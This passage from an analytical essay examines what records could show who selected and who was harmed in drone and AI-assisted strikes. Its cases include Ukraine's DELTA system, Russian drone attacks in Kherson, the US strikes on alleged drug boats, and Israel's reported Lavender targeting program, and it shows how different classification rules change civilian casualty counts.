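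One database does carry an AI label. OECD's *Ukrainian Military AI System DELTA Enables Destruction of Over 130,000 Enemy Targets* (2025) classes DELTA's hits as an AI incident because the system uses AI to help find targets. The entry counts the more than 130,000 targets as one incident. DELTA's AI detects objects in the video the system receives, so the label doesn't show whether any drone chose what to hit.

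Ukraine comes closest to having the necessary data. It buys drones based partly on combat results from DELTA and the points programme, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026), so the state must know which drone model made many of the hits. But the model alone doesn't show who chose the target. A usable log would need at least the following for every launch, including the misses.

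| Entry | What it would establish | Where the information exists |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and the mode set at launch | Whether the drone could select a target | With the crew |
| Time and position of the pilot's lock | Whether a person selected this target | Ground station recording |
| Time the link failed | Whether anyone could still call off the attack | Ground station recording |
| Object the software recognised and chose | What the drone selected, if no one locked on | On the drone, unless it sent the data back |
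| Result | Whether the attack hit, and what | A second drone, if one was there |

With these entries, an analyst could count an attack as a case of autonomous target selection only if no pilot had locked on and the software had chosen the object.

The entry recording which target the software chose is the hardest to obtain. A drone without a link cannot send it back, and the explosion usually destroys the copy on board. The crew's launch settings may then be the only surviving record. They would show that the crew let the software choose a target in a certain area, but not which target it chose. If no second drone was watching, there may also be no record of whether the drone hit anything.

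## Why it is hard to establish who was targeted

Even a complete record of every launch and hit would not show who the victims were or whether the attacker meant to kill them. People who compile tallies tend to use "target" for four different things: what the operator meant to hit, what the software locked onto, what the weapon struck, and who it hurt. Establishing each one requires different evidence, held by different people.

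| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator mean to hit? | Mission file, intelligence reports, the crew's testimony | The attacker |
| What did the software lock onto? | Onboard log, list of object types, last camera pictures | The attacker, or whoever recovers the wreck |
| What did the weapon strike? | Video, wreckage, damage on the ground | Both sides |
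| Who was harmed? | Bodies, witnesses, hospital and death records | People and authorities where the weapon fell |

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 hit its intended target, but the crew had misidentified that target. They followed a white Toyota for hours, believing that it carried explosives for an attack on the airport, and fired a missile at it in a courtyard. The missile hit the car, so a tally of hits would have recorded a success. But the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the explosion killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The military at first defended the strike. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after New York Times reporters had visited the house and pieced together Ahmadi's day from witnesses and security cameras.

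When software aims a weapon, the place planners send it, the object the software searches for, the thing the weapon hits and the people it kills can all differ. In Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, planners sent a Molniya drone to a petrol station, and its software was probably searching for a propane tank. The drone hit a wall and killed three people.

### Named targets and signature strikes

In some strikes, the attacker targets a particular person. Intelligence officers compile a file on that person, and the drone crew tries to confirm that the person on the screen is the one in the file. If the person killed turns out to be someone else, an outsider can in principle prove the attacker's mistake.

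In a signature strike, the attacker doesn't know people's names and chooses them by their behavior, such as loading weapons onto a truck or traveling with armed men. The CIA used such strikes in Pakistan. Investigators can't check whether the dead person was the intended target by comparing names, because the attacker had no name. If a family shows that the dead man was a farmer, the attacker can answer that he behaved like a fighter, and only the attacker has the video of what he did.

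Even long surveillance can fail to show who is inside a building. In January 2015 an American drone strike near the Afghan-Pakistani border hit a compound that the government had linked to al-Qaeda and killed two of the group's hostages, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama said that April that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of them.

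After a strike, someone has to classify each of the dead as a combatant or a non-combatant. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted men of fighting age killed in a strike as combatants unless later intelligence cleared them. In its July 2016 summary, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied that it treated every such man near a target as a combatant. Both accounts could be accurate for different years, but the office's totals aren't detailed enough to show whether they are.

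Such a default matters most in places investigators can't reach. If nobody visits the site, no evidence turns up to clear anyone, and the default stands.

Under Article 50 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, a person must be considered a civilian in case of doubt. The United States never ratified the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. These rules govern the decision to fire. They don't tell researchers how to classify people in their data afterwards, and researchers, unlike commanders, can record a person's status as "unknown".

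The official American count of civilian deaths is much lower than the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's, and different default assumptions about who was a combatant may explain part of the gap. The government attributes the gap to its better intelligence, which could explain another part, since officers may know things about a dead man that his neighbours don't. But officers may also count a man as a combatant when they know nothing about him.

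### Six dead and three civilian counts

Suppose a drone fires on a farmhouse where a militia commander has stopped for the night, and kills six people. The first is the commander, whom the attacker knew by name. The second is a man whom the drone's video shows guarding the door with a rifle. The third is an unarmed man of about 30 who drove one of the cars and whom nobody can identify. The other three are the owner, who was 45 and whose neighbours call him a farmer, and his wife and their nine-year-old son.

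Counts of drone strike casualties use different rules to separate combatants from civilians. One rule counts men of fighting age as combatants unless the attacker's intelligence shows they were not. Another follows the legal presumption and counts everyone as a civilian unless there is evidence that they were a fighter. A third counts as civilians only those whom a source explicitly describes as civilians, and lists doubtful cases separately.

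| Person | Fighting-age men are combatants | Civilian if in doubt | Civilian only if a source says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Combatant | Combatant | Combatant |
| Guard with rifle | Combatant | Combatant | Combatant |
| Unidentified driver | Combatant | Civilian | Unknown |
| Farmer | Combatant | Civilian | Civilian |
| Wife | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian |
| Son | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian |
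| **Civilians killed** | **2** | **4** | **3** |

The civilian share of the dead is therefore 33%, 67% or 50%, depending on the list. Over 100 such strikes, all three lists would show 600 deaths, but they would show 200, 400 and 300 civilians respectively.

More evidence would bring the counts closer together. If a relative proved that the driver ran a taxi and had picked up the commander by chance, and the attacker accepted the proof, he would be a civilian under all three rules. If he belonged to the militia, some disagreement would remain even with every fact known. Under the ICRC's guidance, members of an armed group are fighters only if their continuing role is to fight, so a man who only drives may not qualify, while an army that counts any member would include him.

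None of the three counts shows how many people the attacker targeted. If the crew aimed only at the commander, it targeted one person and killed five others. The civilian count also doesn't show whether the strike was lawful, because the law allows an attack that is expected to kill civilians if those deaths would not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

### What Russian drone videos show in Kherson

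Russian forces hold the left bank of the Dnipro in southern Ukraine and fly short-range drones across the river to Kherson city and nearby villages. The attackers recorded much of the evidence of these attacks.

The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, carried out the main investigation. For its report of 28 May 2025, which UNRIC lists as "They are hunting us", the Commission held 91 interviews with local officials, witnesses and victims, and examined over 600 posts on Telegram and more than 300 videos, according to the Kyiv Independent. The Commission found that since July 2024 Russian drones had repeatedly killed and injured civilians along more than 100 kilometres of the right bank. JURIST's *UN investigators* puts the number of dead at roughly 150.

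The pilot of a short-range drone aims through its camera, and the Commission treated that as evidence of intent. A pilot who follows a cyclist down a street sees the cyclist until the last moment. The clearest cases involve marked vehicles. RFE/RL's *Russian Drone Attacks In Ukraine's Kherson Amount To War Crimes, Says UN* reports the allegation that soldiers deliberately targeted ambulances. An army can't easily explain an attack on an ambulance as a misreading of someone's behaviour.

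A single video can answer the first and third questions in the table at the start of this section, because it shows what the pilot was steering towards and what the drone was about to hit. It rarely answers the fourth because the footage usually ends at impact, so investigators need interviews and local records to learn the victim's name and injuries. They can then check the two kinds of evidence against each other, for example by matching the street in the video with the place a survivor describes.

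The Commission bases its findings on "reasonable grounds", about the same standard that judges at the International Criminal Court apply when they issue an arrest warrant. Those judges need substantial grounds to send a case to trial, and the much higher standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The Commission's findings also concern the conduct of an army more than the guilt of a named pilot.

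The Commission found that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. That crime requires a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, so the Commission had to show a pattern. It pointed to the length of the campaign, the stretch of river it covered and the similarity of the attacks. In September 2025 it reported the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the right bank, according to *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025). By October its findings covered parts of the Kherson, Mykolaiv and Dnipropetrovsk regions, and it had added the crime of forcible transfer because it concluded that the attacks were meant to drive people from their homes (UN News, 2025).

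The last conclusion, that a commander wanted the town to empty, is harder to reach from video than the others. A clip can show that a pilot saw a civilian, but the Commission had to infer the commander's intent from the pattern of attacks.

Russia denies targeting civilians. It doesn't recognise the Commission and has not cooperated with it, so the inquiry had no Russian mission files or crew testimony. In particular cases, pilots could plausibly have mistaken civilians for soldiers, because soldiers near the front sometimes wear civilian clothes and often drive civilian cars, and the cameras on cheap drones are poor. Mistaken identity is a much weaker explanation for attacks on ambulances, or for hundreds of attacks over many months in the same towns.

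The videos are also a limited sample, because Russian units chose which clips to post and may have cut them. The Commission set out to document attacks on civilians, so its files can't be used to estimate what share of all Russian drone attacks along the river hit civilians. If 300 of 1,000 flights were attacks on civilians, the pilots would have been hunting them much of the time, while 300 of 100,000 would be a small part of what they did. Either could be a crime, but the campaigns would be very different. The Commission also couldn't work on the Russian-held bank, where any civilians hit by Ukrainian drones would be.

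### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

Since September 2025 the United States has attacked small boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. The government publishes the number of dead and a video of almost every strike, but seldom says who was on board. A strike on 5 December 2026 killed two people and brought the death toll to at least 248, according to Associated Press' *US military kills 2 in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). The military offered no evidence that the boat was carrying drugs.

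Even the death toll depends on some decisions. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), which calls the strike of 30 November the 73rd that the military had disclosed, reports that the Associated Press counted at least 246 dead by then and the news agency UPI at least 249. The reason may be the people who survive an explosion and then disappear. Isacson and Walsh (2026), in *Killing Spree*, a report by the human rights group WOLA, added up every official announcement to 14 July 2026. The total was 221 people killed in 63 attacks on 67 boats. Of those, 23 had survived the strike but rescuers never found them, and two died in a second strike on the same wreck:

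221 − 23 − 2 = 196 people killed outright.

CBS News' *Death toll from U.S. boat strikes on alleged drug boats climbs* also counted the missing as killed in its total of 199. Nobody has recovered most of the bodies, so the total includes people the compilers presume drowned.

The military has also been slow to give numbers. After a strike on 30 December 2025, it said that men had jumped overboard from two boats, but not how many. According to Airwars, it gave the number, eight, only after The Intercept had reported on discrepancies in its counts. In April 2026 Southern Command, which runs the campaign, told the Pentagon's inspector general that it couldn't provide an account of all its strikes for publication, so it may never have announced some of them.

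Drones carried out only some of these strikes. The military keeps secret which aircraft it used, but Isacson and Walsh cite a New York Times analysis of the videos, which concluded that it used both armed drones, such as the Reaper, and crewed gunships. The total of 248 therefore can't be added to a count of people killed by drones.

After the first strike, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said on television, "We knew exactly who was in that boat" (ABC News, 2025). The rules for the campaign seem to require much less. According to a Washington Post report described by Responsible Statecraft, the order authorising the strikes didn't require the military to identify anyone, only to be reasonably certain that the adult men on board belonged to, or had links with, a designated terrorist organisation. Senator Tim Kaine said that those choosing the targets used three criteria, which he wasn't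 allowed to reveal, and that evidence of drugs on the boat wasn't one of them.

This is close to a signature strike. The military chooses a boat partly for its route and its links, and counts the men on it as members of the group. The Intercept (2025) also found no clear definition of "designated terrorist organizations", and a Southern Command spokesperson later widened the description to include the traffickers' "enablers".

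Journalists have identified some of the dead without official help. Airwars' *Major investigation names 20 victims of US strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) describes months of work by reporters from five countries, led by the Latin American investigative centre CLIP. They had almost no leads on where the strikes had taken place, and had to find the ports that missing men had sailed from. Their information came from relatives, friends and sometimes smugglers. According to Airwars' file on the strike of 14 October 2025, one man, Eduardo Jaime, first appears in a Facebook post from the next day, in which a local radio programme in Venezuela mourned him as a sportsman. A relative later confirmed that he had been on the boat.

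The people reporters identified do not fit one description. Isacson and Walsh summarise Associated Press interviews about nine dead men from the Venezuelan port of Güiria. Most were crewing a drug boat for the first or second time, for at least $500 a trip. They included labourers, a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver, two petty criminals and a well-known local crime boss, Luis Martínez. Martínez died in the strike Hegseth was describing, so American intelligence may have known about at least one man on board. But no report ties him to Tren de Aragua, the gang Hegseth named. Two Trinidadians on Jaime's boat, Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, had told their wives they were coming home from work in Venezuela.

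Twenty names are about 8% of 248, and they are not a random sample. Families who fear the gangs or the police keep quiet, and CLIP's reporters heard of threats against relatives. Relatives may also be more willing to speak about a passenger than about a smuggler. The sample is probably better evidence of what kinds of people were on the boats than of how many there were of each kind.

Another source gives a rough idea of how often a suspicion is wrong. Of the vessels that the US Coast Guard stopped off Venezuela between September 2024 and early October 2025, 21% had no drugs on board, according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*. If the same share applied to the 67 boats hit by mid-July,

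67 × 0.21 ≈ 14 boats

would have been carrying none, with about 46 people on them at the average of 3.3 deaths per boat. The real figure could be lower, because the military may demand better intelligence before it fires than the Coast Guard does before it stops a boat. It could also be higher, because the Coast Guard can stop a boat, search it and let it go, while a strike destroys the means of finding out. Most of the strikes were in the Pacific, to which the 21% doesn't apply.

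Evidence about the individual boats, including whether they carried drugs, would not settle how many of the 248 people killed were civilians, because the dispute is over whether there is an armed conflict. The Trump administration says it is fighting one with the cartels and calls everyone killed a "narco-terrorist", so by its account none of the 248 were civilians. Isacson and Walsh argue that there is no armed conflict, that smuggling is a crime for which police arrest people, and that the strikes are murder. By their account all 248 were civilians, including any who were smuggling cocaine.

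The government holds the intelligence behind each strike and the video from before it. Two lawsuits might make some of this material public, one by Ecuadorian fishermen who survived an attack and one by the families of Joseph and Samaroo.

### Lavender and the bombing of Gaza

In Gaza, software reportedly produced a list of targets much longer than any list of boats. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described an Israeli army program, also called Lavender, that marks people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The program reportedly flagged up to 37,000 people as potential targets.

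The Lavender software reportedly marked people without regard to which weapon would strike them, and Israel bombed Gaza with crewed aircraft as well as drones. The software did its part before any weapon took off. A remotely piloted aircraft or a crewed jet that attacked a person on the list would not count as an autonomous weapon, even though a program had proposed the target.

The officers told +972 Magazine (2024) that the army treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision. In the early weeks of the war an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male, according to the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes. At that speed, one person could get through the entire list in

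37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours,

or about 26 working days of eight hours.

Nover gives Lavender's known error rate as 10% in *Israel's lethal AI*. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been flagged by mistake. The rate reportedly came from a check of a few hundred names, and it measures whether the army's analysts agreed that a person had links with an armed group, not whether the person was a fighter. Abraham's sources said the program sometimes marked police officers, civil-defence workers, or men who shared a name with a militant. Checking that a target is male would catch almost none of these errors.

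The army disputes the description. In its reply to the reports, it said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called the tool a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) describes the disagreement as being over whether the data is only advisory or whether the human review was a "rubber stamp". Nover notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. Both sides agree that a person approved the strikes, but they dispute how much checking went into the approval. The army could settle that by publishing how long officers spent on each name. The six officers' accounts agree in important respects, but outsiders cannot test them or the army's account.

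A list of targets gives little information about who died. The army reportedly accepted 15 or 20 bystander deaths for each junior operative (Fortune, 2024). If a strike killed 15 bystanders and Lavender was right about the target, 1 of the 16 dead would be the person on the list. The 15 and 20 were upper limits, so the average was presumably lower, but a count of correct targets could still leave out most of the people killed.

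Gaza's health ministry publishes the names, ages and identity numbers of the dead but does not record who was a fighter. Only the Israeli army could match this list against the people its Lavender system flagged, which would show how many of those flagged had died and how many of the dead had not been flagged.

Journalists came close in August 2025, when The Guardian, +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that named about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. The health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths, so named fighters made up

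8,900 ÷ 53,000 ≈ 17%.

The reporters counted the other 83% as civilians, which the army disputed. Like the legal presumption, their calculation treats people as civilians by default, so it counts any fighter missing from the database as a civilian.

### When the drone picks the target

A drone that selects its own target can prevent investigators from getting the kind of evidence that made the Kherson findings possible. Many of the 300 videos existed because a pilot watched a live picture that someone could record and post. A drone without a link leaves no such recording, and no pilot sees the victim, so none can later confess, brag on Telegram or testify against a commander.

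Losing the crews' testimony about what they meant to hit may matter less than it seems, because it was already unavailable in some cases. The Commission built its case without the cooperation of Russian crews, and no one from the American crews has publicly explained a boat strike. Losing the video is more serious, because it was the only kind of evidence that the attackers supplied themselves.

One reason to expect better evidence from autonomous drones is that the software's list of object types exists before the attack, so nobody can invent it afterwards as an excuse. Every drone with the same software carries the same list, so one readable wreck can reveal the instructions for a whole batch, whereas a wreck never contains a human pilot's reasons. In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukrainian officials said they could read such a list. An autonomous drone carries part of the target list to the place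 it attacks, while the attacker keeps the boat-strike criteria and Lavender's names to itself.

A list of object types is much cruder than a list of people, though. Suppose the software attacks "person", and that 100 people are outdoors in the search area, five of them soldiers. If the drone attacks the first person it recognises, and the soldiers are no easier to spot than anyone else, the chance that its victim is a civilian is

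95 ÷ 100 = 95%.

The drone's memory would not show which of the two it had struck, because its software never distinguished between them. Investigators would still need witnesses and death records to establish that.

The same record could still be strong evidence for a prosecutor. In Kherson, the argument was that the pilot could see a civilian and attacked anyway. An investigator who had the object list and search area of the drone in the example could argue that its planners knew almost any victim would be a civilian. The case would then be about an indiscriminate attack, and the suspects would be the planners rather than a pilot. The planners could reply that they had expected the streets to be empty, or that the software had worked differently in tests, and the investigator would need their orders and test results to prove otherwise.

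Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that AI weapons may make decisions through opaque "black box" processes, which makes it hard to hold operators criminally responsible for something they couldn't predict or understand. The report also objects to any target profile for people, because such profiles reduce a person to measurements such as weight, heat or sound. It considers even a perfectly readable profile unacceptable and calls for a treaty banning weapons that target people.

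Some parts of a drone's software are harder to examine than others. An examiner can read the label "truck" in a drone's memory in minutes. It is much harder to establish why the network labeled a particular ambulance a truck, because the answer lies in millions of numbers set during training. Examiners could run the same network on pictures of ambulances and measure how often it makes that mistake. If it did so in 30 of 100 pictures, they would have evidence of a foreseeable error, but they still would not know whether that error caused a particular death.

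All of this depends on finding a drone that didn't burn and has readable memory. A manufacturer can cheaply encrypt its next module, and has good reason to now that newspapers have published the contents of the one in Zaporizhzhia.
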